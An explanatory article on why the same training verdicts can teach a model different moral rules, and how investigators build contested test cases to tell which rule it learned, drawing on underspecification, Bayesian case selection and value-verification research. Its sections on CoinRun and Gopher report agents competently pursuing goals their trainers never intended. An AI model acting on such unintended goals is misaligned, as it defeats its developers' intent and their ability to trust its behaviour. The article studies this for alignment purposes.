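# How to tell which general norm a trained model inferred

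## Why can the same verdicts teach a model different rules?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Much of the fine-tuning data consists of verdicts, which are judgments on particular cases. A verdict can be a label, such as "permissible" or "wrong", or a choice, as when a person marks one of two answers as better. A rule, or norm, assigns a verdict to every case it covers, including cases nobody has thought of yet. Developers supply verdicts and hope the model will learn a rule, because people will use it on cases that were not in its training data.

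A set of verdicts nearly always fits more than one rule. Rival rules agree on all the training verdicts but disagree on some other case. When the training verdicts fit more than one rival rule, which is called underdetermination, a model can give every expected answer in training and still judge new cases by a rule its developers never intended.

### How a model learns from verdicts

In the simplest setup, each training example pairs a description of a case with a verdict, without the reasons for it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to raise the probability it assigns to that verdict.

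Chatbots learn much of their conduct from comparisons instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual record as a triple: a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ that a labeler preferred, and the response $y^-$ that the labeler rejected. From many such triples developers train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score $r(x,y)$, and they then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

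$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training pushes this probability up across the whole collection. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88 regardless of which feature of the responses produced it. Suppose every rejected response in the data is a harmful lie and every preferred one is a harmless truth. A reward model that subtracts two points for falsehood then produces the same gaps as one that subtracts two points for harm, so both have the same loss and the data gives no reason to prefer either.

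Real labels are less clear-cut, because people make them under instructions and time pressure. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, a labeler may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds that a label doesn't break down the criteria behind it. A judgment with many dimensions is reduced to one comparison, and the model may learn a surface pattern such as length or politeness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

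Some developers supply rules in words. One example is deliberative alignment, a method that *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) credits to Guan and colleagues. Each training prompt falls into a safety category with a written policy, and the model learns to identify the relevant policy and reason over it when it answers. A written policy eliminates many of the rival rules a model could infer, but someone has to be able to write it, and the model still has to apply it to cases its drafters did not foresee.

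The people who give the verdicts often have no agreed rule behind them. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result but not on the theory behind it. They may all want to protect endangered species, some out of a duty to nature, some for the sake of ecological stability, and some because an obscure species might yield a medicine. They may agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and applies to the defendant Jones, though they have hardly any theory of punishment. Sunstein regarded this mostly as a virtue, since judges who disagree about first principles still have to decide cases and live together. Those judges usually share a modest, low-level rationale, but a preference label leaves out even that. Collecting the abstract principles people share wouldn't be enough either,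 because people often agree on a principle but not on how it applies to particular cases. For example, people who all believe murder is wrong disagree about abortion.

### Three rules that agree on the easy cases

A model trained on verdicts about what people tell each other might learn different rules about speech, such as R1 ("do not say what is false"), R2 ("do not cause false beliefs"), or R3 ("do not cause harm").

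| Case | Example | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Harmful lie | A seller says a car's failed brakes are sound; the buyer believes it and crashes | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| B. Harmless truth | A guide tells a visitor, correctly, that the museum closes at five | allows | allows | allows |
| C. True but misleading remark that harms no one | A guest asks who baked the cake; the host, who was only reading there, says "I was in the kitchen all morning" | allows | forbids | allows |
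| D. Harmless falsehood nobody believes | A man late for lunch says the traffic took a thousand years | forbids | allows | allows |
| E. Truthful disclosure that exposes someone to harm | A neighbor gives a stalker a woman's real new address | allows | allows | forbids |

Cases like A and B can't distinguish R1, R2 and R3, even if the training set contains ten thousand harmful lies and ten thousand harmless truths. C, D and E are contested cases, meaning cases kept out of training on which at least two rival rules give different verdicts. A model that follows R1 will help a user mislead people as long as every sentence is true, and one that follows R3 will approve a soothing lie. A model that follows either R1 or R2 will let the stalker have the address.

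Other rules besides these three also fit the verdicts on A and B. "Do not tell harmful lies" forbids A and allows B, C, D and E. A rule that combines all three prohibitions forbids every case in the table except B. C, D and E can each be forbidden or allowed, which makes eight possible patterns, and the verdicts on A and B are compatible with all of them. With $n$ cases outside the training set, there are $2^n$ patterns.

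### Any finite set of cases fits many generalizations

The best-known version of this point is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains with emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time $t$ and is green, or if it is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after $t$ would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

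"Grue" can seem like a rigged word because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before $t$, green otherwise) would have to mention a time to define "green". Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this symmetry undermines the novel part of the riddle, which purports to show that no account of induction could favor green. Norton still grants the older point that a past pattern can continue in many ways, and this is enough to explain how the same verdicts could teach a model different rules.

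Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have projected hypotheses containing that word many more times. Entrenchment would rule out a moral counterpart of grue, such as "do not lie until the end of 2030, and after that do not cause harm", even though it fits every verdict collected to date. It helps much less in choosing among R1, R2 and R3, because "false", "belief" and "harm" have all long been used in moral argument. When two conflicting hypotheses both have support and neither has the better entrenched terms, Goodman counts neither as projectible.

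Training still produces just one of the several functions that fit the data. Inductive bias is everything other than the data that influences which one. Its sources include the network's architecture, the optimization procedure, the initial parameter values and, in a language model, what it learned in pretraining.

### Why a high test score does not help

Developers usually check a trained model with a held-out test, in which they set aside a random slice of the collected cases, train on the rest, and score the model on the slice. Any kind of case missing from the collection is also missing from the slice. If the collection contains only harmful lies and harmless truths, a model scores 100 percent whether it follows R1, R2 or R3.

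D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem was already widespread in the systems of that time. They called a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Infections initially grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ days therefore looks the same at first as one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ days. Solving the model's equations gives a peak of about 30 percent of the population ill with the first disease and under 5 percent with the second.

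D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. After confirming that the copies had near-identical held-out scores, they gave them stress tests, each designed to probe one particular aspect of behavior. Fifty copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average shows that such classifiers are brittle, which was already known, but the wider spread also reveals underspecification, because copies with nearly the same scores on the ordinary test had learned to handle images differently.

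D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each of them twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All hundred predictors did about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each predictor rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this across professions. The correlation between a predictor's gender preference and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 for some predictors and 0.3 for others. The rules "rate by meaning" and "rate by meaning, with some help from gender stereotypes" had therefore scored almost the same on the similarity task.

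D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which relying on a misleading feature improves a model's score on the training data. For example, a skin-cancer classifier scores better if it relies on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions, so every well-trained copy should pick up the same flaw. In an underspecified pipeline, a predictor without such a flaw is just as accurate, but training may or may not produce it. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind will not determine which predictor training produces.

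Researchers can also search for rival rules deliberately. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models on the same data with an added penalty that forced them to rely on different features. On a task of answering questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image. They concluded that held-out accuracy isn't enough to identify which model will do best on a different kind of data without further assumptions. One such assumption might be that the label "bird" refers to the animal and not to the trees behind it, which the person setting the task knows but the photographs may not show.

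### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known demonstration that a model can competently pursue a coherent rule that its trainers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward in place of verdicts. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so following the rule "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward as following the rule "run to the right-hand end".

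When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skillfully as before. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal. This happened even though the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. Making the training levels less uniform helped. When the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of them, the agent went for it far more reliably. This is encouraging for the rules about speech, because real collections of verdicts presumably contain a few misleading truths and obvious exaggerations among the plain lies. But those few may not be enough. Nobody knows what share of such cases a model needs to learn a moral distinction, and labelers who disagree about case C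 will supply contradictory verdicts on it.

Chance decided which predictor the image classifiers learned, but in CoinRun the same preference appeared across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues suspected that training favors whatever proxy is easier to learn. In a related experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, following color over shape although the reward had never distinguished them. Underdetermination can therefore produce an arbitrary result or a predictable one, and retraining with new seeds reveals it only when the result is arbitrary.

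The effect also appears outside games. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x + y − 3*. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in *6 + 2*, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but this did not override the pattern in the examples.

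More recent evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which examined what a reward model keeps from the language model it is built on. The researchers trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. Each model then scored every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and friendship. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, leveled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with a larger dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference. Even that many did not close the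 gap between either model and one built on a third family, Qwen.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) had found a related effect: reward models slightly favored text from their own base model, even after the models were separated by training data. Ranking single words is different from judging cases, and Christian and colleagues measured a difference in leanings more than a difference in rules. Their result does show that pretraining can give a model a prior preference, somewhat as entrenchment favored Goodman's "green". Experiments that train models on deliberately ambiguous moral data are a more direct test.

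### Two readings of "the rule it inferred"

So far, "the rule the model inferred" has meant two different things. One is the rule that best predicts what the model will say and do across cases, or the followed rule for short. The other is whatever in the network's computation causes the model's verdicts.

Shah and colleagues treated a goal as a summary of a model's behavior. They called the model's behavior in some setting consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it, so anyone who can run the model can check whether its behavior fits. But several goals can be consistent with the same behavior, and which ones fit depends on the range of cases examined. For example, "get the coin" is a good summary if one looks only at the training levels of CoinRun.

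A further test by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent's behavior can differ from the goal its internals suggest. Their agent had two trained components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward a situation promises. The critic's estimates shape the actor during training. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got there. The actor's behavior fits the rule "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and the designers rewarded neither goal. An investigator who inferred the agent's rule from the critic would have predicted the wrong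 behavior.

The same gap can arise with R1. Two models might both forbid every false statement in a large test and allow every true one. One compares each statement with its stored information about the world. The other responds to phrases that liars in novels and court reports tend to use, which happen to accompany all the false statements in the test. R1 describes both models' verdicts on the test equally well, but if someone rewrites the false statements in plain, confident prose, the second model starts allowing them.

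A rule that summarizes a model's verdicts well is enough to predict its verdicts on cases much like the tested ones, even if the cause of those verdicts is unknown. The cause matters for cases unlike those, because a summary that holds only through a correlation fails where the correlation breaks. Some candidate rule will always predict the verdicts better than the others, even if it predicts them badly, but the network may use a mix of cues rather than a single rule to produce them.

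## How are test cases built on which rival rules disagree?

Ordinary test data seldom includes cases on which rival rules disagree, so an investigator usually has to construct them. The investigator first lists the rival rules and words each one so that it yields a definite verdict. They then tabulate the verdicts over many candidate cases, keep the cases on which the rules disagree, and remove anything else that might explain the model's answer. Finally, they record each rule's predictions before the model sees any of the cases.

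### From a list of rules to a table of verdicts

The list of candidate rules starts with the intended rule, followed by simpler rules that happen to fit the training verdicts, as "run to the right-hand end" did in CoinRun, and crude cues such as "forbid anything that mentions a lie". Moral philosophy is a source of more candidates, and a language model can suggest others. Later steps will not recover a rule left off the list.

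The rules are hard to word precisely. In case E, a neighbor gives a stalker a woman's new address. "Do not cause harm" gives no verdict on this case until someone decides whether a speaker causes the harm that a listener then does. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) modeled how people learn concepts from examples. They wrote each hypothesis both as an English description and as a Python program. The program has to return a verdict on every case, so it can't be vague. This works for rules about numbers or colored blocks. But no program could decide whether a brand of shampoo fits what a customer has said, so for a shopping assistant they had a language model judge the fit. Most moral rules can't be written as programs either, so a person or a model has to apply them.

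The table has a row for each candidate case and a column for each rule. The investigator can drop any row in which all the rules give the same answer. If two rules give the same answer in every row, the investigator needs a new case, unless the rules differ only in wording.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, automated this step. They took 657 moral dilemmas and had a language model answer each one in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. Every dilemma came in two versions with opposite defaults. For example, in one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend is ready to put it down and waits for the agent's word. In the other, the friend will put it down unless the agent steps in. Someone who favors euthanasia should answer yes to "Will you have your friend do it?" and no to "Will you stop your friend?"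 Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 dilemmas in which at least one role favored one outcome in both versions and another role favored the opposite outcome in both.

### Removing other explanations

Case E contains the word "stalker", and a model might forbid anything in which a stalker appears. To test for this, a companion case has a stalker ask when the museum closes, and a guide correctly says five. R1 (no false statements), R2 (no causing false beliefs) and R3 (no causing harm) all allow the answer, so a model that forbids it is probably reacting to the stalker.

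Length and emotive wording need the same treatment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) were unusually careful about this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Both phrases in a pair have the same number of tokens, and the moral pairs use the same sentence templates as comparison pairs about manners, prudence and other non-moral standards. They also showed every pair with and without the word "morally", and found that the internal features they had first picked out as moral responded mostly to that word.

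A model's verdict on a famous dilemma may also repeat the most common answer in the literature. Language models have read many discussions of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A new story with the same structure, set in a dairy or a shipping office, is a better test.

Models can also lean toward one answer whatever the question. Lee and colleagues gave their 218 dilemmas to eight models, without any roles, and counted how often each answered no to both versions, which means endorsing opposite outcomes. The rate ran from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also answered yes to both versions 23 percent of the time, so its low rate doesn't show that it was consistent. Averaged over the models, the double no appeared in about 30 percent of the selected dilemmas and 12 percent of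 the rejected ones. The lean toward inaction therefore seems strongest on cases that divide moral theories. If "no" always means "forbid" in a test, the lean will look like a strict rule, so the investigator should phrase half the questions the other way round.

The permitted answers also affect the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values in the abstract and let them reply "depends" or "equal preference". Between 48 and 100 percent of each model's replies were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of those into verdicts. Recording "depends" as a separate answer prevents this but leaves fewer usable verdicts.

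The last step before testing is to settle what each rule predicts. In the speech example, each rule forbids only one of the three contested cases. R2 forbids C (the host's misleading remark about the cake), R1 forbids D (the late man's "thousand years" in traffic), and R3 forbids E. Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, and how they would interpret each possible outcome, before testing any model on a new pair. An investigator who skips this step can later reinterpret R2 to permit what the host said.

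### What one verdict is worth

Suppose an investigator considers R1, R2 and R3 equally likely and assumes that the model's verdict departs from its rule 10 percent of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each rule after a verdict $v$:

$$P(R_i \mid v)=\frac{P(v \mid R_i)\,P(R_i)}{\sum_j P(v \mid R_j)\,P(R_j)}$$

All three rules forbid the harmful lie in case A, so "forbid" has probability 0.9 under each, and that answer leaves every rule at one third. On C, "forbid" has probability 0.9 under R2 and 0.1 under the other two, so that answer raises R2 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.82. The table follows a model that forbids A and C and allows D and E.

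| Verdict | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Forbid" on A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Forbid" on C | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| "Allow" on D | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| "Allow" on E | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

If verdicts depart from the rule 30 percent of the time instead of 10, the same answers give R2 a probability of only 0.73. An investigator can estimate this rate from fresh cases like A and B, on which the rules agree, but the deer experiment suggests that verdicts may depart from the rule more often when the rules disagree.

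It is also possible to work out in advance how much a case is likely to teach. Let $q_i$ be the probability of "forbid" on a case $x$ if the model follows rule $R_i$. The expected information gain, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=h\Big(\sum_i P(R_i)\,q_i\Big)-\sum_i P(R_i)\,h(q_i), \qquad h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the verdict before asking. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the investigator knew the rule, and it comes entirely from the 10 percent of the time that the model departs from its rule. For the harmful lie, both terms equal 0.47 bits, so the gain is zero. For C, the overall chance of "forbid" is 0.37, which makes the first term 0.95 bits and the gain about 0.48 bits. Identifying one of three equally likely rules takes 1.58 bits, so C should provide a little under a third of the information needed.

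### Choosing the next case

The best second question depends on the answer to the first. If the model allows C, R1 and R3 are the serious candidates, and either D or E is worth 0.53 bits. If it forbids C, D and E are worth only 0.19 bits each, because each tests a rule that already looks unlikely. Another case with a true but misleading remark would then be more useful, at about a third of a bit.

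That last figure assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which is doubtful when both come from one model. By the formula, asking about the cake three times and getting "forbid" each time would raise R2 to 0.997. But if the model departs from its rule because it consistently misreads certain stories, the second and third answers add nothing and R2 stays at 0.82. A new story about a different misleading remark adds some evidence, but less than an independent answer would, since it may share whatever feature caused the misreading. Counting stories rather than samples is safer, as is making the stories as different as the rule allows.

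Calculating expected information gain, which *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) calls the Lindley measure, requires a probability for each answer under each hypothesis. The diagnostic system described in that paper therefore uses a simpler score to ask questions. Some substitutes target the wrong quantity. In simulations reported in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), an agent that chose observations to reduce its uncertainty about everything except which hypothesis was true still couldn't decide between two plausible hypotheses after 32 trials. *Raising the Bar* (2024) chose questions adaptively for language models using a related quantity, Fisher information, which favors questions a model is about as likely to pass as to fail. This efficiently measures how far a model conforms to a set of values, but it produces a score and doesn't identify a rule.

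There are infinitely many possible cases, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had a language model propose a limited number and then scored each with the formula. The scoring is necessary because a model's proposals may not be informative. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tested AI agents on a game in which they must discover a hidden rule about scenes of colored blocks by building their own scenes. Agents that relied on general vision-language models proposed scenes that were less informative than random ones. Of these agents, the one that predicted labels best got 81 percent right but found the rule in only 16 percent of games. Another agent, which had built-in knowledge of the game and chose scenes to separate the remaining candidate rules, predicted 71 percent of labels correctly and found the rule in 92 percent of games. Its lower accuracy is unsurprising, since a scene's label is hard to predict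 when the remaining rules are evenly split on it.

### Rules that nobody listed

The probabilities in the table add up to one over R1, R2 and R3, so the 0.98 for R2 shows only how it compares with the other two. Another possible rule is R4, "do not gain from a false belief you have caused". It forbids the harmful lie, because the seller gets the buyer's money, and the host's remark, because the host gets credit for the cake. It allows B, D and E, so all its verdicts match R2's. If R4 had been on the list from the start with an equal share, R2 and R4 would both have finished at 0.49, and no number of cases like these would separate them. A case that would separate them is a surprise party where a friend says, truthfully, "I have to work late on Friday" so that the guest of honor suspects nothing. R2 forbids this and R4 allows it.

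One partial remedy is to add a fourth column for "some other rule" that gives each verdict a probability of one half. If all four columns start with equal shares, the new column ends at 0.09 and R2 at 0.89 after the four verdicts in the table. The number is crude, but the new column's share grows when the model's verdicts fit none of the named rules.

### A driver's test for values

Sometimes an investigator has a narrower question, which is whether an agent shares the tester's values at all. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a kind of "driver's test", the smallest set of questions that would settle this for any agent. They represented values as a reward function $R(s)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(s)$, in which $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a situation and $\mathbf{w}$ gives their weights. An agent that prefers one course of events to another,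 $A$ to $B$, must have weights that satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\big)>0$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along the way, counting later ones for less. Each such answer confines the weights to one side of a plane. The tester works out the region in which every policy that is best for the agent is also best for the tester, then discards the questions that do not help to mark its boundary. In the speech example the features would be falsehood, false belief and harm. C differs from the harmless truth in B only by the false belief, so ranking C below B shows that false belief has a negative weight. D and E do the same for falsehood and harm.

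The number of questions depends on what the agent can report. With $k$ features, Brown and colleagues proved the following bounds for an exact test:

- One question is enough if the agent can state its weights.
- At most $k$ questions are enough if it can state its reward for a given situation.
- At most $k(d+1)$ are enough if it can state the long-run value of situations and actions, where $d$ is the largest number of situations that can follow from one action.

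If the agent can only compare courses of events, a logarithmic number of random comparisons describes the region accurately. A tester who can build any environment and read off the agent's entire policy in it provably needs only two environments to check approximate alignment across all environments with the same situations and rewards.

On a small grid representing an island, a test needed only two comparisons: whether the agent would rather reach the goal than keep wandering, and whether it would rather cross land than water. In a driving simulation with an artificial human whose values were known, one six-question test was perfectly accurate. A pilot using real people's preferences reached 72 percent accuracy.

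The proofs assume that the agent always maximizes some reward and that its reward uses the same features as the tester's. A language model whose verdicts depart from its rule one time in ten violates the first assumption. A model that follows R4 violates the second, because gain isn't one of the tester's features. Brown and colleagues also showed that exact verification is impossible when the tester can only observe which actions the agent takes, since the agent might act differently the next time. Testing a chatbot by its verdicts is arguably much closer to that situation than to the ones the proofs cover.

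### Keeping many reward functions in play

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the same Bayesian method to language models, but with a continuous range of reward functions instead of a short list of rules. They trained models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from behavior alone by comparing each trained model's outputs with the original model's outputs on the same prompts. Each candidate reward was a weighted sum of features taken from the model's own representation of the text, and they modeled preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is a probability distribution over the weights, and a wide distribution means that many reward functions still fit.

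Bou and colleagues fed in the comparisons in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round had produced. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-determinant of the covariance, which measures how spread out the distribution is, was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. Accuracy at predicting which of two outputs came from the trained model was almost the same, at 76 and 75 percent. But when they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first round's estimate, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on estimates from later rounds produced fluent text and cut toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

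That last comparison is better evidence than the narrowing itself. The method treats the comparisons as independent, so the distribution would tend to narrow even if the true reward were not a weighted sum of those features. A test with irrelevant keywords inserted in prompts was more encouraging. The spread of the estimated reward distinguished affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. The method also used whatever comparisons the prompts produced and did not look for contested ones. Bou and colleagues leave choosing data by uncertainty to future work.

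### Generating cases in bulk

Writing contested cases by hand is slow, and a handful of stories can't support a conclusion about a general rule. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used templates. Each template has three switches: whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting. GPT-4 filled in the stories. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will deprive residents of it for a while, and in some versions a city mandate would close the park regardless. Three switches give eight versions of each story, so 50 stories made 400 cases. A rule that looks only at outcomes gives the same verdict whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and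 a rule against using harm as a means does not. (Changing one feature at a time is also a method in its own right.)

Test cases built from templates still need checking. Fränken and colleagues had 80 people rate the harms and benefits in ten of the stories, and used only the mild ones in their main experiment, because a severe harm can mask the effect of everything else. GPT-4 often confused means with side effects when it wrote both versions together, so they generated the two separately under human supervision. If a generator confuses two rules, it will label cases with the wrong verdict, and the investigator will blame the tested model for the mistake.

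People and both tested models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, judged harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect. None of them showed the expected difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Their rules may ignore that distinction, or the stories may have failed to convey it, since failing to act here meant not stopping a colleague, which is unlike the usual examples. Without the human answers, the missing difference could easily have been taken as a finding about the models.

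*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of this kind. A model specification is a developer's document setting out the principles its models should follow. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that bring the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user about to face a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs. They also rewrote requests so that the user leans toward one side, and ended up with more than 410,000 requests.

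To find useful test cases, researchers collected answers from twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored each of the competing values. They kept requests on which the scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial divergence. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. On the requests where those models disagreed most, all five answers violated the specification 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Some of these failures occurred because the specification's principles conflict. For example, refusing a risky but possibly legitimate request breaks the instruction to assume good intentions, while granting it breaks a safety restriction. Because no answer to such a request follows the specification, the case can't show whether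 a model complies, but it can show which principle the model puts first.

Selecting cases on which models disagree takes little work because nobody has to write out the rules, but it doesn't identify the rival rules or show which one each model follows. It also excludes cases on which all twelve models follow the same unintended rule, and those may be the cases a developer most needs to see.

### When experts disagree about what a rule implies

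In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three models judged compliance and often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it noncompliant because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both applied the same principle about factual accuracy, but o3 read it much as R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet more nearly as R2.

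Human specialists disagree in similar ways. One might say the neighbor in case E causes harm, while another might say only the stalker does. Language models playing philosophers can't settle such questions, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating the five roles they used as authorities on the traditions those roles represent.

The simplest response is to have several people fill in the table independently, without seeing the tested model's answers, and to drop the cases on which they disagree. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators chose the intended version as better, at least four saw the intended kind of standard in it, and their ratings of how moral the difference was fell within set limits. They chose these criteria before collecting any ratings, and 227 of 242 pairs passed. The annotators did not know which category each pair was meant for.

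Dropping disputed cases is a drawback when they are the ones that matter in practice. If the dispute is about what the rule means, splitting the rule is usually better. R3 becomes R3a, "do not do harm directly", which allows E, and R3b, "do not knowingly help others do harm, or do it yourself", which forbids it. The model's verdict on E can then help show which of the two it inferred.

When the readings of a rule can't be separated, the investigator can include the doubt in the calculation. If six of ten specialists think R2 forbids the host's remark and four think it doesn't, the probability of "forbid" under R2 falls from 0.9 to 0.58. The case then provides 0.19 bits of information instead of 0.48, and a "forbid" answer raises the probability of R2 to 0.74 instead of 0.82. This adjustment is sound for a single case but misleading over many, because whichever reading the model has learned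 will probably apply to all of them.

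## What do experiments with deliberately ambiguous training data show?

An investigator who tests a finished chatbot on contested cases usually has no independent way to check the diagnosis. The training data may be secret, and even the developers may not know which rules it fits. Some researchers therefore create the ambiguity themselves. They pick two rules, train a model on examples that fit both exactly, and then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. For the rules about speech, this would mean fine-tuning a model on only harmful lies and harmless truths, then asking it about the host's cake, the late man's traffic and the stalker. Because the researchers know which rules their data fits, they can change one thing about the training and see whether the test detects the difference.

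Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, put the design into symbols. Two rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each label a case $x$ as 0 or 1. Every training example $(x,y)$ satisfies $h_1(x)=h_2(x)=y$, and every test case satisfies $h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)$. If $f(x)$ is the trained model's answer, its accuracy $A(h)$ on a rule $h$ is the share of test cases on which the two match:

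$$A(h)=\frac{\text{number of test cases with } f(x)=h(x)}{\text{number of test cases}}$$

The accuracies on $h_1$ and $h_2$ always add up to 1, because the model agrees with exactly one of the rules on each test case. A model that scores 0.95 on $h_1$ clearly leans toward it, but a model that scores 0.5 may be guessing, giving the same answer every time, mixing the two rules, or following a third rule that nobody considered.

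A model may also be unable to apply one of the rules. If it can't work out what a listener will believe, it can't follow R2 (no causing false beliefs), and its failure to do so isn't evidence of which rule it would learn if it could apply both. Experimenters can check for this by training another copy of the model for each rule, on data that unambiguously fits that rule, and testing whether each copy learns to follow its rule.

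### What people infer from a few violations

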